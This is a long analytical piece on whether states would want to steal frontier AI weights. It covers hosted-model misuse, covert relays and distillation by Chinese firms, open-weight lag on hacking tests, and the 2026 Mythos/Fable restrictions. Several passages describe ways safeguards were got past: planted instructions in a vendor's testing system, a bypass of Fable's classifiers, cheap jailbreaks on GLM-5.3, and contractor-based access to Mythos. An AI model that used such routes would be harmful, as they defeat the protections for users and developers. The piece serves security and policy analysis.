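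Even a complete list of state-linked users might leave out the people who would steal weights, because governments divide hacking between services. In Russia, for example, APT28 belongs to military intelligence and Midnight Blizzard to foreign intelligence. In the Chinese cases, the users seem to have included police officers, propaganda contractors and, in GTG-10007, students whose link to the state is uncertain. A provincial police office that uses ChatGPT to polish its reports probably has no say in whether China breaks into an American AI company.

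The people who would benefit from a theft may not be the hackers described in the reports. The kind of unreleased model that interests Banerjee would mainly help a country's AI developers, so its hackers' use of Claude for phishing is weak evidence of how valuable stealing one would be. A government could order a theft for those developers even if all its hackers were satisfied with their commercial accounts.

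A provider may also see only one team's part of an operation. Unless the teams that apparently took over GTG-1002's access also used Claude, Anthropic would have had no prompts showing what they did next.

### Users who never chose Claude

Some state-linked users appear in Claude's traffic even though they never chose to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were silently sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing Claude's answers back. Both companies also saved some of these exchanges to train their own models.

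Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period. The people who had written the requests thought Kimi was answering them. Moonshot sent the requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which would not look unusual for an ordinary customer.

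One Kimi user was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, according to Anthropic. This user loaded surveillance data about one person from a CCTV archive and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities and institutes connected with a state-owned electronics group. Another Kimi user, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, revealed code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

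DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using certain coding tools, then sent requests from some of those customers to Claude Opus. The tools included Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also run with other companies' models, so a customer using it had not necessarily chosen Anthropic's model.

Some of the relayed requests came from an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence, and they exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Others came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. One of its tools used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

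Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, used its own models to answer customers but later replayed the conversations to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic therefore also received these customers' messages, although Claude had never answered the customers.

The user in Chengdu and the IT operator had both picked Chinese services, perhaps because of price or habit, or because they wanted to keep their data away from American companies. Their requests are therefore not evidence that they wanted Claude, let alone its weights. If Anthropic had not traced the relays, the user in Chengdu would have looked like a military customer who had got around its block on China, and the IT operator's requests would have suggested that people handling Russian defence data were willing to trust an American model. The large intrusion campaigns are better evidence that hackers wanted Claude, because GTG-1002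 and GTG-20006 built their systems around it deliberately.

The relays also mean that a Chinese agency may not escape American monitoring by using a Chinese company's hosted model. The agency can't be sure where its requests go unless it runs the model itself.

Anthropic's account is an accusation by a competitor. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours. But China's internet regulator took the accusation seriously enough to open an inquiry into both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had questioned staff at both but had not decided on any penalty by late September. Although the inquiry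 doesn't confirm the accusation, it suggests that Beijing objects to companies exposing data to Anthropic, even if two of China's leading AI companies were willing to risk it.

### How much hosted use should change someone's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the sceptic gives the reports so little weight. Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that a particular state has a high demand for stolen weights, and then learns that its hackers use hosted models. If this is 90% likely when demand is high and 80% likely when demand is low, the new level of confidence is

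(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 33%.

The discovery hardly matters because it was almost as likely with low demand as with high demand. Suppose the person instead learns that the state has probed the servers where a developer stores its weights. If such a probe is 30% likely when demand is high and 5% likely when it is low, confidence that demand is high rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.125, or 72%. A probe is much less common than hosted use in this example, but it is six times as likely when demand is high as when it is low, while hosted use is only 1.125 times as likely.

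The table adds two more cases, also with invented numbers.

| What the person learns | Likelihood if demand is high | Likelihood if demand is low | Confidence in high demand, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers use hosted models | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| The same, if states that want weights tend to avoid hosted models | 70% | 80% | 27% |
| Hackers send phishing emails to a developer's staff | 40% | 20% | 46% |
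| Hackers probe a developer's weight storage | 30% | 5% | 72% |

In the second row, hosted use slightly lowers confidence that demand is high. A state that badly wanted a private model might already be keeping its work off foreign services, so finding a state's hackers there would be a small sign of low demand. People who read the misuse reports in opposite ways disagree about whether the ratio is above or below one. The sceptic thinks it is close enough to one that the answer makes little difference.

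A state's hackers would probably use hosted models even if the state had no interest in stolen weights, because accounts cost almost nothing, and criminals and lone activists use them too. If the chance of hosted use under low demand were 40% instead of 80%, confidence that demand is high would rise to 49%, but a figure that low is hard to reconcile with the reports.

A large number of misuse reports adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the reports aren't independent. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together raise confidence from 30% to 58%. Ten misuse reports would raise it less, because once it is clear that a state's hackers find hosted models useful, a tenth example mostly confirms the same fact.

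The calculation gives no reason to think that demand is low. Someone who was 70% confident that demand is high would be 72% confident after learning about hosted use.

### The public record of attempts on weights

The more informative kind of evidence is scarce. The public record contained no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but it does include a few attacks on AI companies, one of which is directly connected to hosted use.

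OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected China-based group that used ChatGPT to research vulnerabilities, write code and support phishing. It was also sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees and to governments around the world at the time. Fiegerman's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) reports that the group posed as a ChatGPT user and asked staff for customer support. The attachments contained malware that could take screenshots and copy data, according to the news report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees*. OpenAI's security controls stopped the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes.

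Fiegerman writes that the attempt revived fears that Beijing wants to steal sensitive information from leading American AI companies. But malware that copies data from an employee's computer has many uses, and the hackers might have wanted customers' conversations, research plans, or passwords that would eventually get them closer to the weights. The case resembles the third row of the table more than the fourth.

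The SweetSpecter case also shows how little a provider may learn from prompts. The Washington Times (2024) reports that OpenAI received a tip from an unnamed source whose security team had seen SweetSpecter sending the emails. OpenAI also relied on a credible source's assessment to link the ChatGPT accounts to the group. It therefore learned of an attack on itself with outside help, even though the attackers were using its model. But the same group was both an everyday user and a possible thief, so the case counts against drawing too sharp a line between the two.

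Russian-speaking criminals made a more explicit attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-50020, says they tried more than a dozen ways to get access. The hackers planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. They then used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They never reached the unreleased model or broke into Anthropic's systems. The group was after money, and Anthropic describes the group's goal as access to the model, which need not mean taking the weights. The case is evidence of criminal interest in unreleased models but weak evidence of what states want.

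Official accusations of theft can mislead because they often refer to distillation. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused foreign actors of trying to "steal American AI" (Ticong, 2026, *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'*). The memo concerned large-scale distillation, as did the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI.

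The scarcity of publicly reported attempts is weak evidence that states aren't trying to steal weights. In the invented example, a probe was 30% likely under high demand and 5% likely under low demand. If every probe became public, hearing of none would lower confidence in high demand from 30% to 24%. If only one in five became public, confidence would fall only to 29%.

One in five may be too high. A successful thief has good reason to stay quiet. A developer might not notice an attempt, or might not disclose it for fear of alarming customers and investors. A company can more easily announce a failed phishing campaign, as OpenAI did, than admit that someone has copied its most valuable file. Governments may also keep what they know secret to protect their sources.

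### Appetite, skill and persistence

The best reply to the sceptic is that the reports still contain a lot of information about possible thieves. They describe state-linked hackers who want foreign technology, have the skill to get it, and return after a ban. All of this would matter in an attack on an AI company.

GTG-20006 stole drone technology, and a service willing to do that is unlikely to refuse on principle to steal from AI companies. But it could not have opened an account to use a drone maker's unannounced product, as anyone with a false identity and a little money can with most commercial models. The drone theft is a closer comparison for a model that a state can't reach through any account.

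The evidence of the groups' skill is mixed. GTG-10007 found unreported flaws in the kinds of systems that protect large companies, but it may not have been working for a state. SweetSpecter's emails did not get past OpenAI's controls. Breaking into hotels and government mailboxes doesn't prove that a group could copy a huge file from a closely guarded server unnoticed.

Hackers' persistence after account bans is the weakest evidence in the reports of how they would approach theft. A hacker loses very little when another account is banned, but a failed break-in at a developer could alert its security team and make the next attempt harder.

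Stealing weights is worthwhile when p × (Vw − Va) > C + E. Skill raises p, the chance of success, and E is smaller for a state that doesn't mind being caught. The reports give some information about p and E, but they don't measure Vw − Va, the extra value of a copy. They are more useful to a developer deciding how well to guard its weights, since a group that now targets embassies and drone makers could be ordered to attack an AI company instead.

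## Whether open-weight models and distillation meet the same demand

When a state must hide its work from American companies, or their models refuse to do it, Va is usually the value of the best open-weight model. Government testers and independent researchers have measured several times how far these models trail the best closed ones, especially for hacking.

### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

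Testers usually express the difference between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that does about as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

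The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how it was built. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that the models had to attack without human help. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill or can't sustain a long task.

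Later results fall in roughly the same range.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months |
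| AISI, December 2026, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), the research group Epoch AI counts the lag back from October, when the article appeared. AISI's method of comparing release dates would give only four or five months, since Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch's count is more useful for a state deciding whether to steal a model, because the state can only use the open-weight models that exist when it decides. By this count, the lag is shortest just after a strong open-weight release and grows until the next one.

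GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some come from only a few tests.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows more clearly what a weaker model can't do. In the assessment, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and asked for working exploits. The best closed models wrote exploits that could run any code the attacker chose in an average of 20 cases, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did.

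The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so a real company's network would probably be harder to attack.

CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the results compare an open-weight model with something close to a stolen copy. An ordinary customer would get less help with hacking from the same closed models. If a provider blocks the work, a weaker open-weight model may be more useful. Axios reports, for example, that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help.

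Open-weight models had improved a lot by December 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although Moonshot didn't release the weights until November, a month after the model itself. AISI thinks open-weight models' lag behind closed ones has "broadly held". Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

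### The gap in other work

Estimates of the lag in general ability disagree more. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. CAISI then tested GLM-5.2 and judged its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, a model six months older. The two organisations use different tests, and Epoch averaged several models while CAISI assessed one at a time.

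These figures don't show the gap steadily closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell and then stayed about the same, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Benchmarks may also understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in everyday work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including data analysis and short research reports. Mantell and Stewart say the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, but open-weight models struggled even with those. An intelligence service that wants a private model to analyse documents might therefore gain more from stealing a closed model than the hacking tests suggest.

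### What GLM-5.3 offers a hacker

The best open-weight models may already be good enough for some purposes. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A government could easily afford that, and an attacker would not need an account at an American AI company.

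Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a reason to stress the danger of Zhipu's model, but Epoch's Firefox experiment supports the claim about the model's ability. The safeguard results hardly matter for a state that runs the model itself, because it can remove the safeguards.

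In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that even the earlier model could transform hacking. He thinks that most hackers, including those in quasi-state campaigns, aren't held back by any one difficult task and would gain most from private AI agents that help with many tasks. If he is right, a state's hackers could get much of what they want from a model several months behind the best ones. TeamT5 found that Chinese groups passed over Kimi K3 because it cost too much, which supports this for routine attacks.

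In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) questions how dangerous Mythos Preview was, repeating his earlier argument that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He concluded that a public release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

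Lambert's argument suggests that a stolen copy of Mythos might also have been less valuable than people feared. But he was looking for visible damage, and a spy service with such a model would try to avoid causing any. The service could also have used the model for months before other hackers had anything comparable.

### State-linked hackers who run their own models

Capable open-weight models are available, but there is little evidence that state-linked hackers run them privately. The clearest case is UNC6508, an allegedly Chinese group that Google linked to open-weight models running in victims' cloud accounts, where the victims paid for the computing. It would be reckless for a state to run a stolen model this way, because the victim's investigators might find the weights and discover the theft. If investigators found an open-weight model, the hackers could download it again.

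APT28's malware also used an open-weight model, Qwen, but sent its requests to Hugging Face. The Chinese propaganda teams ran models locally, and the defence researcher connected software to an internal model. Both are better examples of private use, but neither involved breaking into networks.

These few cases probably understate private use of open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic find misuse in their own records, but nobody has similar records of a model running in a military computer centre. Outsiders learn about such use only if hackers run the model on someone else's machines, leave traces in their malware, or mention it to a hosted model. The public cases show that some state-linked users consider open-weight models good enough for some of their work, but not how common this is or whether the same users would also like a better model.

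### The distillation campaigns

Chinese companies have also tried to narrow the gap by distilling American models. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven of them since February 2026, and it has published exchange counts for five. An exchange in this table is one request and Claude's reply. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
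|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers a much shorter period, and its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also include more than the material the companies copied into their models. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

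Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the responses to train three versions of Qwen. Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research, including the design of new models. A company doesn't always need its own accounts to copy a model this way. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

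The US government supports the general accusation. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and say the copying goes back to at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns, since a government can know what its companies are doing and merely allow it.

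The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and Anthropic's records make the broader claim of copying credible.

Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks in July, calling it a standard technique. The American agencies accept that it is a legitimate method in AI research but object to how these companies used it, through false accounts and against the providers' terms. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about whether a customer may use distillation to build a competing model.

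### What distillation copies and what it misses

A distilled model can pick up not only facts but also methods, such as how to plan a long programming job or when to use a tool. Anthropic says that the original's safeguards don't carry over but its general reasoning does, so the new model may become more capable in biology or hacking even if the copied conversations contain little about either.

But a distilled model learns from only a sample of what the original can do. It may fail on problems unlike those in the sample, and its size and earlier training also limit what it can learn. A stolen copy has none of these gaps because it is the same model.

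| | Distilled model | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Part of the original's, best in areas the copier sampled well | All of the original's |
| Tasks the provider blocks | Few direct examples to learn from | Available once the thief removes the safeguards |
| Training | The copier must train a model of its own | None needed |
| Which models the copier can reach | Those it can question, or whose answers it can buy | Any whose weights the thief can find and take |
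| Later versions | The copier can collect new answers after each release | The thief must break in again |

People disagree about how closely distilled models match the originals. The White House said in its April 2026 memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

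Moonshot's models support both sides. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable has strong safeguards against hacking, so its answers probably contained few examples of how to write an exploit, and Kimi K3 did badly at writing them. The Decoder, a technology news site, also suggested that distillation might explain the poor scores. Three months later, however, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 in attacking networks. As of its September report, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos. Moonshot may have benefited from the general reasoning in other models' answers, but its own research probably contributed too.

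After its failed attempt on Fable, Zhipu collected answers to hacking problems from another American company's leading model. GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model for hacking, although nobody has shown how much of its ability came from those answers. Reuters' sources also differed on how much distillation had helped Chinese models in general. One American official said Washington considered it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

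### What the campaigns imply about theft

The campaigns are strong evidence that Chinese companies want the abilities of American models. But a company that keeps copying after a ban, as Alibaba did, may not also want the weights, even though they would give it all of those abilities at once.

The campaigns could equally show that the companies have found a cheaper way to get most of what they want. Both can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American model would be worth 100 to a Chinese developer, whose own model is worth 60 without distillation and 85 with it. The developer has good reason to distil, because it gains 25. But a stolen copy would then add only 15 instead of 40, and it would add even less if distillation worked better.

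The companies' choice of distillation is also weak evidence of what the Chinese state would choose. A company that distills a model against the provider's terms risks losing its accounts, but it can usually get more. If it broke into the provider's servers, it would risk prosecution and sanctions, and it may not have the skill to succeed. It might therefore choose distillation even if it valued the weights far more. An intelligence service already breaks into foreign networks, and could pass a stolen model on to the same companies.

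Distillation is partly a substitute for stealing weights, but it also makes stolen weights more valuable, because a thief could use them for distillation. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which it says makes the collected answers less useful for training. Someone with the weights could record the full reasoning and generate as many examples as their chips allowed, with no provider to ban them. The weights may therefore be worth more to a company that already knows how to train models this way than to one that doesn't.

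The first effect is probably larger for a hacking unit that only wants a good private model. Such a unit doesn't care whether Zhipu improved its model by distilling Claude or through its own research, as long as the model works. Russia, Iran and North Korea also benefit, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many models they have improved through distillation. Each such release raises Va for all of these states without their having to distil or steal anything.

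### How a wider or narrower gap would change demand

Any lead that a stolen model gives is temporary if open-weight models keep improving. Suppose closed models become more useful to a hacking unit by r units of monthly value each month, and open-weight models follow the same path L months behind. A copy stolen today is worth r × L more per month than the best open-weight model. That lead shrinks steadily and disappears after L months, so the total gain is the area of a triangle:

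½ × r × L²

This table uses an invented value of 5 for r. The last column assumes the unit needs two months after the theft to get the model working, during which open-weight models catch up somewhat.

| Lag of open-weight models | Lead at the time of the theft | Total gain if the copy works at once | Total gain after a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 30 | 90 | 40 |
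| 12 months | 60 | 360 | 250 |

Halving the lag cuts the gain to a quarter, and a short delay can remove most of what is left. A narrower gap moves Va closer to Vw in the rule for when theft is worthwhile, so even a theft that is likely to succeed may not justify its cost and risk. A wider gap does the opposite. But the gap only matters for work where an open-weight model is the state's best alternative. If a hosted account already does the job better, Va stays the same until open-weight models overtake it.

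Demand for stolen weights can change even if the lag stays the same, because it also depends on r, the rate at which closed models improve. If closed models start improving twice as fast and open-weight models still trail by six months, the gain from theft doubles. Something like this happened in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Until open-weight models caught up, a stolen copy of either would have offered an unusually large lead.

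The formula also assumes that a lead is worth the same whenever the state has it, which is wrong for finding unknown flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A hacker with a stolen copy in April could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. A hacker who waited months for GLM-5.3 would have had to look for flaws the defenders had missed. For this work, even a few months' lead could be worth much more than the table suggests.

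American efforts to stop distillation could make stolen weights more attractive. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to detect suspected copiers and subtly alter the answers they receive, so that those answers are less useful for training a copy. If this works and Chinese companies can't make up the difference through their own research, open-weight models will fall further behind. Developers that succeed in blocking distillation would then have more reason to guard their weights, though this isn't a reason to allow distillation.

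Chinese developers could also decide to publish less. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and that Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If such companies kept their best models closed, the Chinese government could probably still use them. Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with each new closed model.

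## Whether restricting the strongest models makes theft more attractive

American developers already keep some abilities of their best closed models from ordinary customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By June, OpenAI was also giving unrestricted use of its strongest hacking models only to vetted security researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). State hackers who want such a model could try to steal its weights, but they could also settle for a weaker model or get into an approved user's account.

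### The trade-off in holding a model back

State hackers have little reason to steal a strong model that its developer sells to everyone, because they can use it immediately. Holding the model back denies them that help but makes theft more attractive, since a stolen copy would give them something they can't get elsewhere.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 20 state-linked groups each get 70 units of value from the AI they already have, and an unrestricted copy of a new model would be worth 100 units to each.

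| Developer's policy | Value of each group's best access | Total gain to the 20 groups | What a stolen copy adds for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release with weak safeguards | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| Public version that blocks most hacking | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| No public release | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Withholding the model makes a stolen copy six times as attractive as it would be after a general release, but hackers still gain much less overall. A group that stole the model would gain 30, and it would have to share the copy with 16 other groups before their combined gain matched what a general release would give all 20.

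These numbers measure how useful a model is to hackers, not how much damage they do with it. One group with a secret copy might do far more damage than 20 groups whose prompts a provider can see. Restriction also puts more pressure on the developer's security. Suppose an attempted theft has a 20% chance of success, and the expense and risk of trying add up to 3 units. After a general release, the average gain from an attempt is only 1 unit before subtracting those 3, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. If the developer withholds the model, the average gain is 6 units, and the developer would have to reduce the chance of success below 10% before the attempt stopped being worthwhile.

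### Mythos and Fable from April to November 2026

Anthropic used two of these policies in 2026. It first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in important software before hackers found them. Mozilla, for example, used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Two months later, Anthropic released a public version of its next model with strong safeguards.

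| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 21 April | News breaks that outsiders have been using Mythos Preview since the first day |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
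| 26 June | The government allows a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic put classifiers between Fable and its users. When the classifiers detect a request that involves hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, or that appears to be meant for distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers got nearly everything the model could do. But in Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers, Fable made no progress on hacking tasks.

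A state with a Fable account can already use the model for translation, ordinary programming and document analysis. Stealing the weights would add the hacking and biology that the classifiers block, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers. The thief would then have a model as capable as Mythos 5 without having to locate weights labelled Mythos 5. Anthropic also offers Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If this means keeping copies of the weights in more data centres, the public release gave thieves more places to steal them from.

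Anthropic also began storing all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability for 30 days, even for business customers and on other companies' platforms. The covert platform for life scientists had reached Claude through partners that stored nothing, and the new rule closed that gap. Storing traffic makes misuse easier to investigate, but it would also give an intelligence service another reason to keep its secrets off these models.

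By November Anthropic was restricting more than its top model. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it invites security teams to apply for advanced hacking abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well. As verification spreads to cheaper models, hackers have fewer good Claude models to fall back on. But every newly approved organisation has staff, passwords and suppliers that a hacker could use to gain access.

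### The June export controls and the reported Chinese access

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered non-citizens living in the United States, among them some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality as they used the models, so it suspended both. According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

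A day later, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported for the news site Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. He could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic told him that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the controls.

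David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave another reason. He said the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing to fix it. Amazon researchers had found the bypass. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding. Weaker models the company tested, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the bypass gave hackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, and so hardly changed the value of stealing Fable's weights.

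Later reports offered a possible explanation for the suspicion about China. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post account that cited US officials. The officials said the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic then gave access to about 50 more and took several days to name them. One of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

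Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China, but other companies in its parent group have large interests there. It denied having ties to China. Anthropic named SK Telecom as a local partner when opening an office in Seoul on 17 June.

The Washington Post's sources said the delay over the names led the government to consider export controls. But according to Wired, Anthropic removed SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked, and nobody was threatening controls at that point. In its account, the controls resulted from the separate dispute over Amazon's finding.

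The export controls and the Amazon finding are on the public record. Chinese access to Mythos is still a suspicion, which anonymous sources attributed to the government, and those sources may have meant SK Telecom, an approved customer. None of these reports alleges that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic could end SK Telecom's access immediately, which it could not have done if the company had a stolen copy.

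How the dispute ended also suggests that the safeguards mattered more than China. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to steps meant to limit abuse of Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted 18 days.

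### Using someone else's access to Mythos

A better-documented leak of Mythos had already happened in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The report relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documents Bloomberg's reporters had seen.

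One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model, based on information about the company's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

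David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He added that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, but an intelligence service could plausibly find a helpful contractor too.

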